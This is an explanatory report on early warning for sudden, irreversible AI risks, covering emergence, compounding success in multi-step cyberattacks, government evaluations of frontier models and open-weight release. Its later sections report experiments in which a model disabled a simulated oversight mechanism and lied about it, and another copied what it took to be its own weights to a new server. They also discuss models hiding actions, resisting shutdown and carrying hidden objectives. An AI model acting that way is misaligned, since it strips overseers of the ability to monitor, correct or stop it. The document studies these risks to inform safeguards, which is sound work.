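# Sudden and irreversible AI risks: the case for early warning and checks before deployment

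## What is the case for early warning of AI risks?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and, as agents, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Like any widely used technology, they also cause harm, which societies mostly deal with after it occurs. Victims complain, journalists and researchers document the problem, and developers, courts or regulators correct it. Many researchers and several governments doubt that this will be enough for every AI risk. They worry about a small class of risks that could grow from negligible to serious before anyone has time to respond, and cause irreparable harm. For these risks they propose early warning, which means signals to watch, thresholds that trigger action, and tests that a developer must complete before deploying a model.

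### Risk, capability and the stages of risk management

The proposal uses terms from safety engineering. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a scientific assessment backed by 30 countries, defined a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, such as loss of life, injury or social disruption. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If someone uses a model to help grow a dangerous pathogen, that use is the hazard, the illness and deaths are the harm, and the risk depends on how likely the attack is to succeed and how many people it would kill. If risk is calculated by multiplying probability by severity, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a million deaths is the same risk as the certainty of a hundred deaths, since both come to a hundred expected deaths. Part of the case for early warning depends on whether people should treat the two alike.

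Some standards define risk differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product safety standard, ties risk to the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the broader definition, a company could put a late product launch and a mass poisoning on the same list of risks. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition for frontier AI.

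A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. A chatbot may be able to write malicious code yet refuse nearly every request for it because its developer trained it to refuse. Bengio cited an experiment in which a little further training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on only ten examples of harmful text, undid its safeguards. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model much, so it probably already had the ability, and the training made it more likely to use it. A test in which a model behaves well can therefore miss a danger that a determined user could bring out. Besides capabilities, risk depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards surround it.

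The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into four connected activities. Organisations identify risks by finding and describing them. They analyse and evaluate each risk by estimating its level and comparing that with a criterion for what is acceptable. They mitigate it by making the harm less likely or less severe. They govern the process by settling who makes each decision, who checks it and who answers for it. The activities form a cycle, since a new model or a new use can reopen a question that seemed closed. Other authors divide the process differently (Ziosi and colleagues add a planning stage at the start and set governance aside), but the differences are mostly in labelling. Early warning involves all four activities, because someone has to find the signal, judge whether it crosses a threshold, have a safeguard ready,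 and hold the authority to delay a release that colleagues want.

### From the smoke alarm to the evidence dilemma

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the meeting would try to establish a "smoke alarm" type of system for AI, according to a press report at the time, *AI needs smoke alarm for safety, say ministers*. The comparison was optimistic in one respect, because designers of smoke alarms know what they need to detect. The UK Government warned in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that an AI system's design, uses and training data can interact in ways that are "near impossible to predict".

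The chair's statement from the summit (UK Government, 2023) refers to testing the next generation of models before their release, partly through partnerships with AI safety institutes, the public bodies that some governments have set up to study and test advanced models. Participants left more ambitious policies to later summits in South Korea and France. The governments present also agreed to support the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, later chaired.

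In the first full edition, published in January 2025, Bengio and the other 95 experts described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait and capabilities leap forward, society may be unprepared or mitigation may be impossible. The experts thought that early warning systems might reduce the dilemma, and they described two designs already in development. One triggers specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and the other requires developers to supply evidence of safety before releasing a model. When the evidence is unclear, the first design allows the release to go ahead, while the second delays it.

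In a June 2025 study requested by California's governor, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argued that evidence-based policy should draw on prediction as well as observed harm, using models, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies. They thought the science of evaluating AI was too immature for policymakers to insist on randomised trials, as medicine often can, so policymakers would have to accept a wider range of systematic analysis.

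In the second edition of the international report, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues restated the evidence dilemma with a stronger warning than in 2025 that acting too early could entrench ineffective measures or even do harm. They attributed the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their own models that outsiders do not. Research can narrow the scientific gaps, but policymakers also need access to what companies already know. Even good evidence might not be enough, since commercial competition can push companies to release quickly regardless of test results. Neither edition recommends particular policies, and the dilemma does not by itself favour acting early.

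### The argument in five premises

To get from the dilemma to a positive case for early warning takes a longer argument. Set out in steps, it rests on five premises:

1. Some AI risks can grow faster than institutions respond.
2. Some of the resulting harm is irreversible.
3. For risks with both features, learning from accidents fails.
4. Informative signals exist before the harm.
5. Acting on those signals costs less than waiting.

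If all five premises hold, the sensible policy for such risks is to look for the signals and act on them before the harm occurs. The last two premises matter more than they may seem to. Someone may agree that we would learn from accidents too late but doubt that any useful signal exists. That person has reason to prepare hospitals and computer networks for a shock without notice, or to oppose building the model at all, but not to invest in warning systems.

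It is an empirical question whether a risk can develop faster than institutions can respond, whether people can still learn from accidents in time, and whether warning signs appear before the harm. Whether the harm is irreversible is also mostly an empirical question, but it requires some judgement, because harm also counts as irreversible when repair would be so expensive or slow that it would mean little to the people affected. The premise about cost is mainly a value judgement. Data can show what it costs to delay a product, but not how large a moderate, guaranteed loss people should accept to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

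The point of no return is the moment after which no available action prevents the harm, and it may come well before the harm is visible. A warning helps only if its lead time, the interval between the warning and that moment, is longer than the time people need to respond. Suppose a developer publishes a model's parameters on 1 March, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can copy, run and modify. Within days thousands of copies exist, and in September someone uses one of them in an attack. The point of no return for recalling the model fell in the first days of March, six months before any harm was visible. A test that revealed the danger in February would have left a few weeks to act, while an investigation in October would come too late for a recall. The copying in this example is realistic. Bengio noted that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the leading open-weight models of its day, fits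 on a USB stick, and that nobody can roll back every copy of a published model.

Academic cheating with general-purpose AI is a mundane risk, but it is the clearest recorded case of fast onset. Bengio reported that it went from negligible to widespread within a year, and ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its launch. Bengio and colleagues observed that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Rules can also become outdated quickly. Some governance schemes decide which models need closer management by how much computing power was used to train them, but developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it is used, which a training threshold does not count. This is good evidence that AI risks can spread fast through adoption, but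 weaker evidence that dangerous capabilities themselves arrive in jumps, which researchers dispute.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that safety practice in traditional high-risk industries developed gradually by learning from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators work out why, the manufacturer changes a part or the airline changes a procedure, and later flights are a little safer. Stelling and colleagues argue that a harm that is irreversible or global in scale removes the feedback loop that made this gradual improvement possible.

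Aviation can learn from a plane crash, even though it is irreversible for the people on board, because the damage is limited. The rest of the fleet is still there, and so are the people who will apply the lesson. Learning from accidents comes too late only when the first bad one is already too large to accept, or when the same fault does damage in many places before anyone can correct it. The second could clearly happen with AI. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw can affect everything that depends on the model.

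Older industries also try to anticipate disasters. Aircraft and reactor engineers trace in advance how the failure of one component could bring down the whole system, and some nuclear regulators require operators to estimate the probability of certain events and keep it below a set limit. Bengio described these methods as useful models for AI but hard to transfer, because developers do not understand the inner workings of their systems well enough to guarantee that a system will not do a given thing. Frontier AI also lacks aviation's long record of accidents.

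People can still learn from AI accidents. Small failures and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) may have the same causes as larger failures. Bommasani and colleagues favour a reporting system for harmful events partly because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. The third premise is therefore strongest for disasters that have no smaller precursors of the same kind, and a good incident record weakens it for other disasters.

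Early warning depends on informative signals, and there is at least one encouraging case. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies acted on test results without waiting for an attack. However, the tests had failed to exclude the danger without demonstrating it, and the absence of an attack afterwards would not show whether the safeguards had prevented one. Bengio and colleagues also found that performance in tests does not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment, so a test that finds no danger is weak evidence of safety.

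A false alarm can delay useful work in medicine, research and education, and the people harmed by the delay may not be the people it protects. In practice, companies decide how to weigh that harm against an uncertain disaster without stating what they decided. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers, and each earned less than 25% for defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still reveals one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders then have little to challenge.

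### Which risks the argument covers

The first two premises distinguish risks by how fast they arrive and whether anyone can undo the harm, which gives four cases.

| | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fraud with cloned voices | A biological attack planned with AI help |
| **Slow onset** | Falling demand for early-career writers | Lasting loss of human judgement through reliance on AI |

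The five-premise argument concerns only the top right-hand cell. Voice-cloning fraud can spread quickly, but ordinary correction works on it. Banks can refund customers, police can prosecute, developers can tighten their filters, and investigators learn from each wave of scams. A slow response means more victims, so speed still matters, but a late response is still possible. "Reversible" describes the typical case, but a refund will not repair everything for someone who has lost their savings and their trust in a relative's voice.

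Governments have time to respond to AI's effects on the labour market, and the means to remedy them. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of declining demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Governments can watch these figures over several years and adjust training, taxes or benefits as the evidence becomes clearer.

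Some AI harms could be irreversible but slow. Early studies suggest that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and some researchers fear that such effects could add up until people can no longer oversee the systems they depend on, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues call highly speculative. Institutions have time to gather evidence and act on a slow risk, provided that somebody is looking for it. It would still be wrong to wait for the full harm, because the risk could pass its point of no return unnoticed. Slow risks therefore call for monitoring over years more than for an alarm tied to the release of a particular model.

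Deciding which AI risks are both sudden and irreversible requires a forecast. The usual candidates are AI-assisted biological attack and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Evidence on biological attack is hard to assess because much of the relevant research is secret and nobody knows how much the need for materials and laboratory skill still limits attackers. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. A year earlier, Bengio had reported that expert opinion on its likelihood within the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. A critic can therefore accept the reasoning for early warning and still hold that no AI risk yet belongs in this category.

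## Can dangerous AI capabilities appear suddenly?

The first premise of the case for early warning is that some AI risks can grow faster than institutions respond. Arguments about this premise often focus on whether AI models acquire new abilities in jumps. But risk also depends on who can use a model and what they do with it, so it can grow suddenly even while the model's abilities improve steadily.

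### Four kinds of suddenness

A capability appears suddenly if a model can do something that a slightly smaller or older model could not do at all. Test scores can jump even when the underlying ability has not, because a test may give no credit for partial success or because someone may find a better way to elicit the ability. Access to a model can also change suddenly, when its developer releases it or a thief copies it. So can its use, when people who already have access start using it for a new purpose, perhaps because it has become cheaper or easier to run.

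Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows that access to a capability can change separately from the capability itself. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release and gave it only to about 50 industry partners to strengthen their defences. In June the US government banned access to Mythos worldwide, then changed its mind and lifted the ban at the end of the month (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*).

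A jump in capability can be hard to tell from a jump in use. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found that the number of serious software vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. A better model could explain the surge, but so could more spending on the search. Anthropic's programme offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models could already find many of them. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in the software tool curl and reported four false positives, but curl is heavily audited and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI therefore left open how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, though it had no doubt that the model was much better at exploiting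 them.

Misuse can also spread because a tool becomes easier to use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that some non-technical users may still find it daunting to install Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, but that this barrier is dropping quickly, partly because chatbots can talk them through it. A test of the model before release would not detect that later change, or a later theft of the model.

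### The debate over emergent abilities

The dispute about sudden capabilities goes back to 2022, when Wei and colleagues described some abilities of language models as "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition, in which an emergent ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart, performance stays at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Wei and colleagues also found many abilities that improve smoothly with scale, some that get worse, and some that never rise above chance.

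If dangerous abilities were emergent in this sense, a developer could test a model and find nothing, then train a larger one that had the ability in full. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the idea in 2023, arguing that many of the jumps came from the way the tests were scored. Suppose that a test asks for a five-digit number and gives a mark only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score 59%. The score rises almost twentyfold even though accuracy per digit less than doubles.

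*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan by Google DeepMind researchers for making future, highly capable AI safe, reviews this literature. It reports that most apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, came from tests that scored exact matches or multiple-choice answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, progress looked smoother and more predictable. Other apparent jumps came from comparing too few models. With five data points spread over a vast range of computing power, even a smooth curve can look like a step. Ruan and colleagues (2024) were able to predict several of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Owen (2024) could predict average performance across many tasks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power, but scores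 on individual tasks were often unpredictable.

This work did not explain away every jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes experiments with small language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten versions of each size that differed only in their random starting values. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, when the model learned a particular internal pattern for relating words to one another. The paper also reports an earlier finding that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely depending on their starting values, and that larger models are more likely to succeed. If the same holds for far larger frontier models, a smooth average over many training runs would do little to help a company that trains its largest model only once predict what that model will be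 able to do.

The scoring argument also matters less for safety than it may seem. Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, four correct digits do not open a safe with a five-digit code. They add that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump, when they know what to look for. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues is still useful for early warning, because it shows that a test with partial credit can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail test hides, if someone designs it in time.

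### How smooth progress produces a sudden risk

Many serious harms require a long chain of actions, and the mathematics of the five-digit number applies to them too. Suppose a cyberattack takes 32 steps, a model succeeds at each one independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model then completes the attack with probability *p*³².

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
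|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08%, or about 1 attempt in 1,260 |
| 90% | 3%, or about 1 in 29 |
| 95% | 19%, or about 1 in 5 |
| 98% | 52%, or about 1 in 2 |

When models succeed at between 80% and 98% of steps, each gain of two percentage points roughly doubles their chance of completing an attack. If models start at 80% and gain two points every three months, after a year they will succeed at 88% of steps but complete fewer than 2% of attacks, so anyone who counts completed attacks will see almost none. After two years they will complete 27%, and three months later 52%. The risk can therefore rise suddenly even though success at each step improves no faster in the second year than in the first.

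Under the same assumptions, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* can finish a task of up to ln *s* / ln *p* steps with probability *s*. A model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task, and at 99% the length rises to 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that single-step benchmarks can show diminishing returns while the length of task a model can carry out keeps growing exponentially.

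The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated attack of this kind on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so a moderate improvement in average steps came with the first full takeovers by any model in this test.

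A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated attack, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. The developer had not announced a new model in between. Both simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

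The simple formula fits these results only loosely. If every attempt had ended at its first failed step, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step, and an average of 22 would imply nearly 98%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 21% of its attempts, but it finished none, and Mythos Preview should have finished about 46%, but it finished 30%. Ten attempts per model are too few to rule the formula out, but a few unusually hard steps would also produce this shortfall. Hard steps can make progress more sudden, because a model that learns to get past the one step that stopped it may already be able to do the rest.

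The assumption of independence fails in other ways. A capable agent may notice a mistake and correct it, so a failed step need not end the attempt. An early mistake can also spoil every later step. When failures cluster in the same runs like this, more of the remaining runs succeed from start to finish than the table predicts. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The original error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model, Claude, read and labelled the runs, and because the sample contained only failures, it does not show how often agents recover. But the results suggest that recovery was a weak point, and improving it could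 quickly raise the success rate on long tasks.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that agents' results on one large set of tasks roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the work. At a constant risk, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human one day would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, which would make agents more likely to complete long tasks than a constant risk implies.

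Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such data cannot show that the failure rate declines within a task. Suppose an attempt has a 90% chance of surviving each hour on half of all tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. On average, 60% of attempts survive the first hour and 45% survive both, so the failure rate appears to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second. The rate is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because most attempts at the hard tasks fail in the first hour and drop out of the count. Zhao proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task instead. Under strong assumptions, the runs of five frontier models in an older data set were evidence against a declining risk, while in a newer data set the result depended on how the human times had been obtained. The constant rate remains a reasonable starting point, but it is not precise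 enough to give the exact success rate of an attack.

### Steady trends and rapid gains

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model has a given chance of completing it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled every 207 days at a 50% success rate and every 204 days at 80%. Requiring the higher reliability made the horizons four to six times shorter, but they grew at nearly the same rate.

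Later estimates show faster growth, but they differ. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. AISI used METR's results for an 80% chance of success to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. On its own cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The estimates need not contradict each other, because they use different tasks, models, starting dates and success rates, but they lead to very different plans. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 207 days grows about 3.4-fold, one that doubles every 4.2 months about 7-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days about 17-fold. AISI could not tell whether the latest models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview had succeeded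 in every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's suite, so the suite could no longer measure the limit of the model's abilities.

Progress looks steadier on the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the index, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In a September 2026 data insight, it put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The pace therefore changed once and then stayed fairly constant for two years.

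Progress in a single field can be less even. When Epoch AI built a version of its index using only cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Developers and governments worry about specific dangers such as cyberattacks, so an index for a single field matters more to them. A network operator who had planned by the trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than expected.

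FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, shows how fast a score can rise while the general index rises steadily. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% 14 months later. The two scores come from different sets of problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and, in June 2026, replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the early score, but not by enough to explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the early score on the rest would have been only about 9%.

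A likely explanation is that the problems were of similar difficulty. When a test contains only very hard problems, models score close to zero until they are capable enough, and then they quickly come to solve most of them. Progress that looked ordinary on the general index would therefore have looked sudden to someone who watched only that score. When a dangerous ability appears depends in the same way on how difficult the harmful task is, and few people know in advance how much ability the task requires.

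### Whether progress stays smooth

Shah and colleagues base much of their safety plan on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. If so, a developer that increases these inputs gradually can test each model, learn from it and prepare for the next. Shah and colleagues accept that surprises will happen, but expect them to be rare, limited to narrow abilities, and too small to take a model from incapable to reliable in one step.

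They argue, partly from history, that when thousands of researchers work on many parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part rarely transforms the whole, because the other parts hold it back. Grace and colleagues (2021) searched the history of technology for sudden leaps and found several worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but Grace judged the chance of such a leap in AI to be fairly low. Within AI, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy on a task jumped from chance level to more than 90%. The two they describe, one for GPT-3 and one for GPT-4, each involved roughly ten times as much computing power or more. Developers seldom increase computing power that much at once, though it has happened.

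This is good evidence against a sudden leap in general ability, but it is less reassuring about a specific danger, because 90% is a demanding standard. Shah and colleagues justify it by saying that the risks they worry about most involve complex plans that a model must execute reliably. Reliability does matter when the first failure would expose the attacker, but an attacker who can easily try again does not need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one in ten will succeed 97% of the time. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 would therefore be a tolerable surprise by DeepMind's standard, but a serious problem for anyone with a poorly defended network.

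Approximate continuity also makes no promise about time. If AI systems take over part of the work of AI research, research effort could itself grow very quickly, and capabilities with it. Shah and colleagues consider this plausible and set out a simple model from economics. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software and *I* for research effort. Software then improves at the rate

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^(−*β*) · *I*^*λ*

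where *θ* is a constant, *λ* describes how much extra effort helps, and *β* describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Better software gets more research out of the same machines, so effort becomes *I* = *cA*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, every improvement speeds up the next one. If it is smaller, progress slows down even though machines are doing the research.

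The evidence on whether *λ* is larger than *β* is inconclusive. Erdil and colleagues (2024), cited by Shah and colleagues, estimated the ratio of *λ* to *β* at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is still possible. In four other areas, where the data are poorer, their median estimates were above 1, but not statistically significantly so. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which biases it toward faster progress, but it also holds the number of computers fixed, which biases it toward slower progress. In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of the arrival of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate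 dramatically.

If research did accelerate in this way, a year's progress could take a few weeks while capabilities kept following the same smooth curve against computing power and research effort. A developer that tested its models every six months would then see a very large jump between tests. A developer that tested after each fixed increase in computing power and research effort would see no jump, but would have much less time between tests to act on the results.

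## Which AI harms cannot be undone?

The second premise of the case for early warning is that people sometimes cannot repair the damage AI causes. If they always could, having too little time to act would matter less. To test this premise, we need to know what "irreversible" means, when a harm becomes irreversible, and how AI could cause such a harm.

### Degrees of irreversibility

In a trivial sense nobody can undo anything, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. A more useful definition, which he also discusses, is that harm is irreversible when people cannot restore the earlier state on a relevant timescale, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. This makes irreversibility a matter of degree:

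- **Repair is physically impossible.** Nobody can bring back the dead.
- **Repair is possible but too slow.** A felled forest may grow back, but not in the lifetime of the people who depended on it.
- **Repair is possible but too costly.** Police could in principle delete every copy of a stolen file by searching every computer in the world, but no government could afford the search and few citizens would accept it.

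The philosopher Neil Manson (2007) similarly distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversibility" and asked whether each was purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Sunstein (2018) also points out in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that a remedy can fall short. For example, a court can award money to a bereaved family, but the family may not regard the loss as repaired.

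Permanent harm is important only if it is also serious. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, which does not grow back but hardly needs special protection. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes difficulty of reversal, speed and significant impact among the features that help to identify a systemic risk.

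### The point of no return, the harm and its detection

A harm can become unavoidable before it begins, and it may go unnoticed even after it has begun. For example, a worker who inhaled asbestos fibres in 1960 might not have fallen ill until 1990. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that when scientists established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

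The point of no return also depends on how long the available remedy takes. Suppose an attack will come on 1 December. If defenders need three weeks to fix the vulnerable software, they must start by 10 November. If the only remedy is a vaccine that takes a year to develop and distribute, they must start a year before the attack. Leicht and Phillips-Robins draw this contrast when discussing Mythos, where a few weeks' notice might have been enough for software defenders, but vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer. Preparation can therefore move the point of no return later, because a government that already has a stockpile can still use it in November.

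*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, by Kokotajlo, applies the same reasoning to AI systems that seize power. It argues that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk, which could be years before any AI system visibly rules. In one hypothetical scenario, a developer still has a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and competitors are about to release their own. In another, AI has become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow it down. Kokotajlo adds that people's influence over the future might fade over several years, in which case there would be no single decisive date.

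### Four ways AI could cause irreversible harm

| Mechanism | Point of no return | Onset of harm | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | The pathogen spreads beyond the reach of containment | The first people fall ill | Doctors recognise an unusual outbreak |
| Published or stolen weights | Copies leave the developer's control | Someone uses a copy in an attack | Investigators trace the attack to the model, if they ever do |
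| Loss of control | Nobody can shut the system down any longer | The system does serious damage | Operators notice, perhaps late if the system conceals its actions |
| Lasting change in institutions or power | The people who would reverse the change lose the means to do so | People suffer from decisions they cannot contest | Gradual and open to dispute |

After a biological attack, it may be too late to save the first people who fall ill but still possible for doctors to prevent an epidemic, though containment can fail. Chin describes the sequence as a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (someone releases a biological agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Even with such a model, an attacker still has to obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, but AI could help with some of this work. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed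 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and that only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. Researchers have also used AI to design a significantly modified virus, although it infects bacteria, not people.

However, trials of how much AI helps novices have given mixed results. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. Deaths from an attack would be irreversible, but it is unclear how much AI adds to the chance of one.

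Once copies of a model's weights are circulating, nobody can recall them all, but it is less certain how much harm they will do. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a report from mid-2025, found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models up to then, though it warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Theft could put an even more capable model into circulation. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A developer might also not notice a theft, and so not know that its model could no longer be recalled.

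Loss of control is irreversible almost by definition. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for it: an AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The system might then hide its actions, copy itself to other servers and resist shutdown. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) compare this copying to computer worms, which have long been able to spread and avoid detection.

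Laboratory experiments have produced parts of this sequence. A model that researchers had told to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about its actions. In at least one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to a new server. But the models tested by the end of 2025 could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Some experts dismiss the risk because they expect that AI will never acquire all the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider even human extinction plausible. The experiments cannot settle this disagreement because they show separate abilities in artificial settings, while a real loss of control would require many of them together over a long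 period.

AI could also change institutions permanently without any system escaping control. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that competition could force companies, governments and armies to hand more decisions to AI and cut back on expensive human checks. An organisation that had dismissed the people who did the work would find it hard to go back. Power could also shift between countries. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a government that allows exports of advanced chips may be unable to get that computing power back when it needs it for national security.

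The evidence for this fourth mechanism is the weakest, because it consists mostly of arguments about incentives. Societies often reverse institutional changes, for example when courts break up monopolies or voters remove governments. A shift in power becomes irreversible only if those who gain from it can also disable the courts, elections or rivals that might reverse it. Some researchers fear that a small group could do something like this by hiding its own objectives in widely used AI models. Others expect security measures to prevent it, and so far researchers have demonstrated only simple hidden objectives.

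### Why nobody can recall published weights

Open-weight release is the clearest case because the developer takes the irreversible step deliberately and on a known date. When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, users can send requests but never receive the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists the controls that a developer keeps by hosting a model and loses by publishing its weights.

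| Developer's response to a new danger | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Update the safety filters | Protects against misuse by every user at once | Users can ignore the update or remove the filters |
| Block a malicious user | Revoke the user's access | The user already has a copy |
| Look for misuse | Monitor requests and answers | Cannot see what people run on their own computers |
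| Withdraw the model | Shut it down for everyone | Remove the official download, but existing copies still work |

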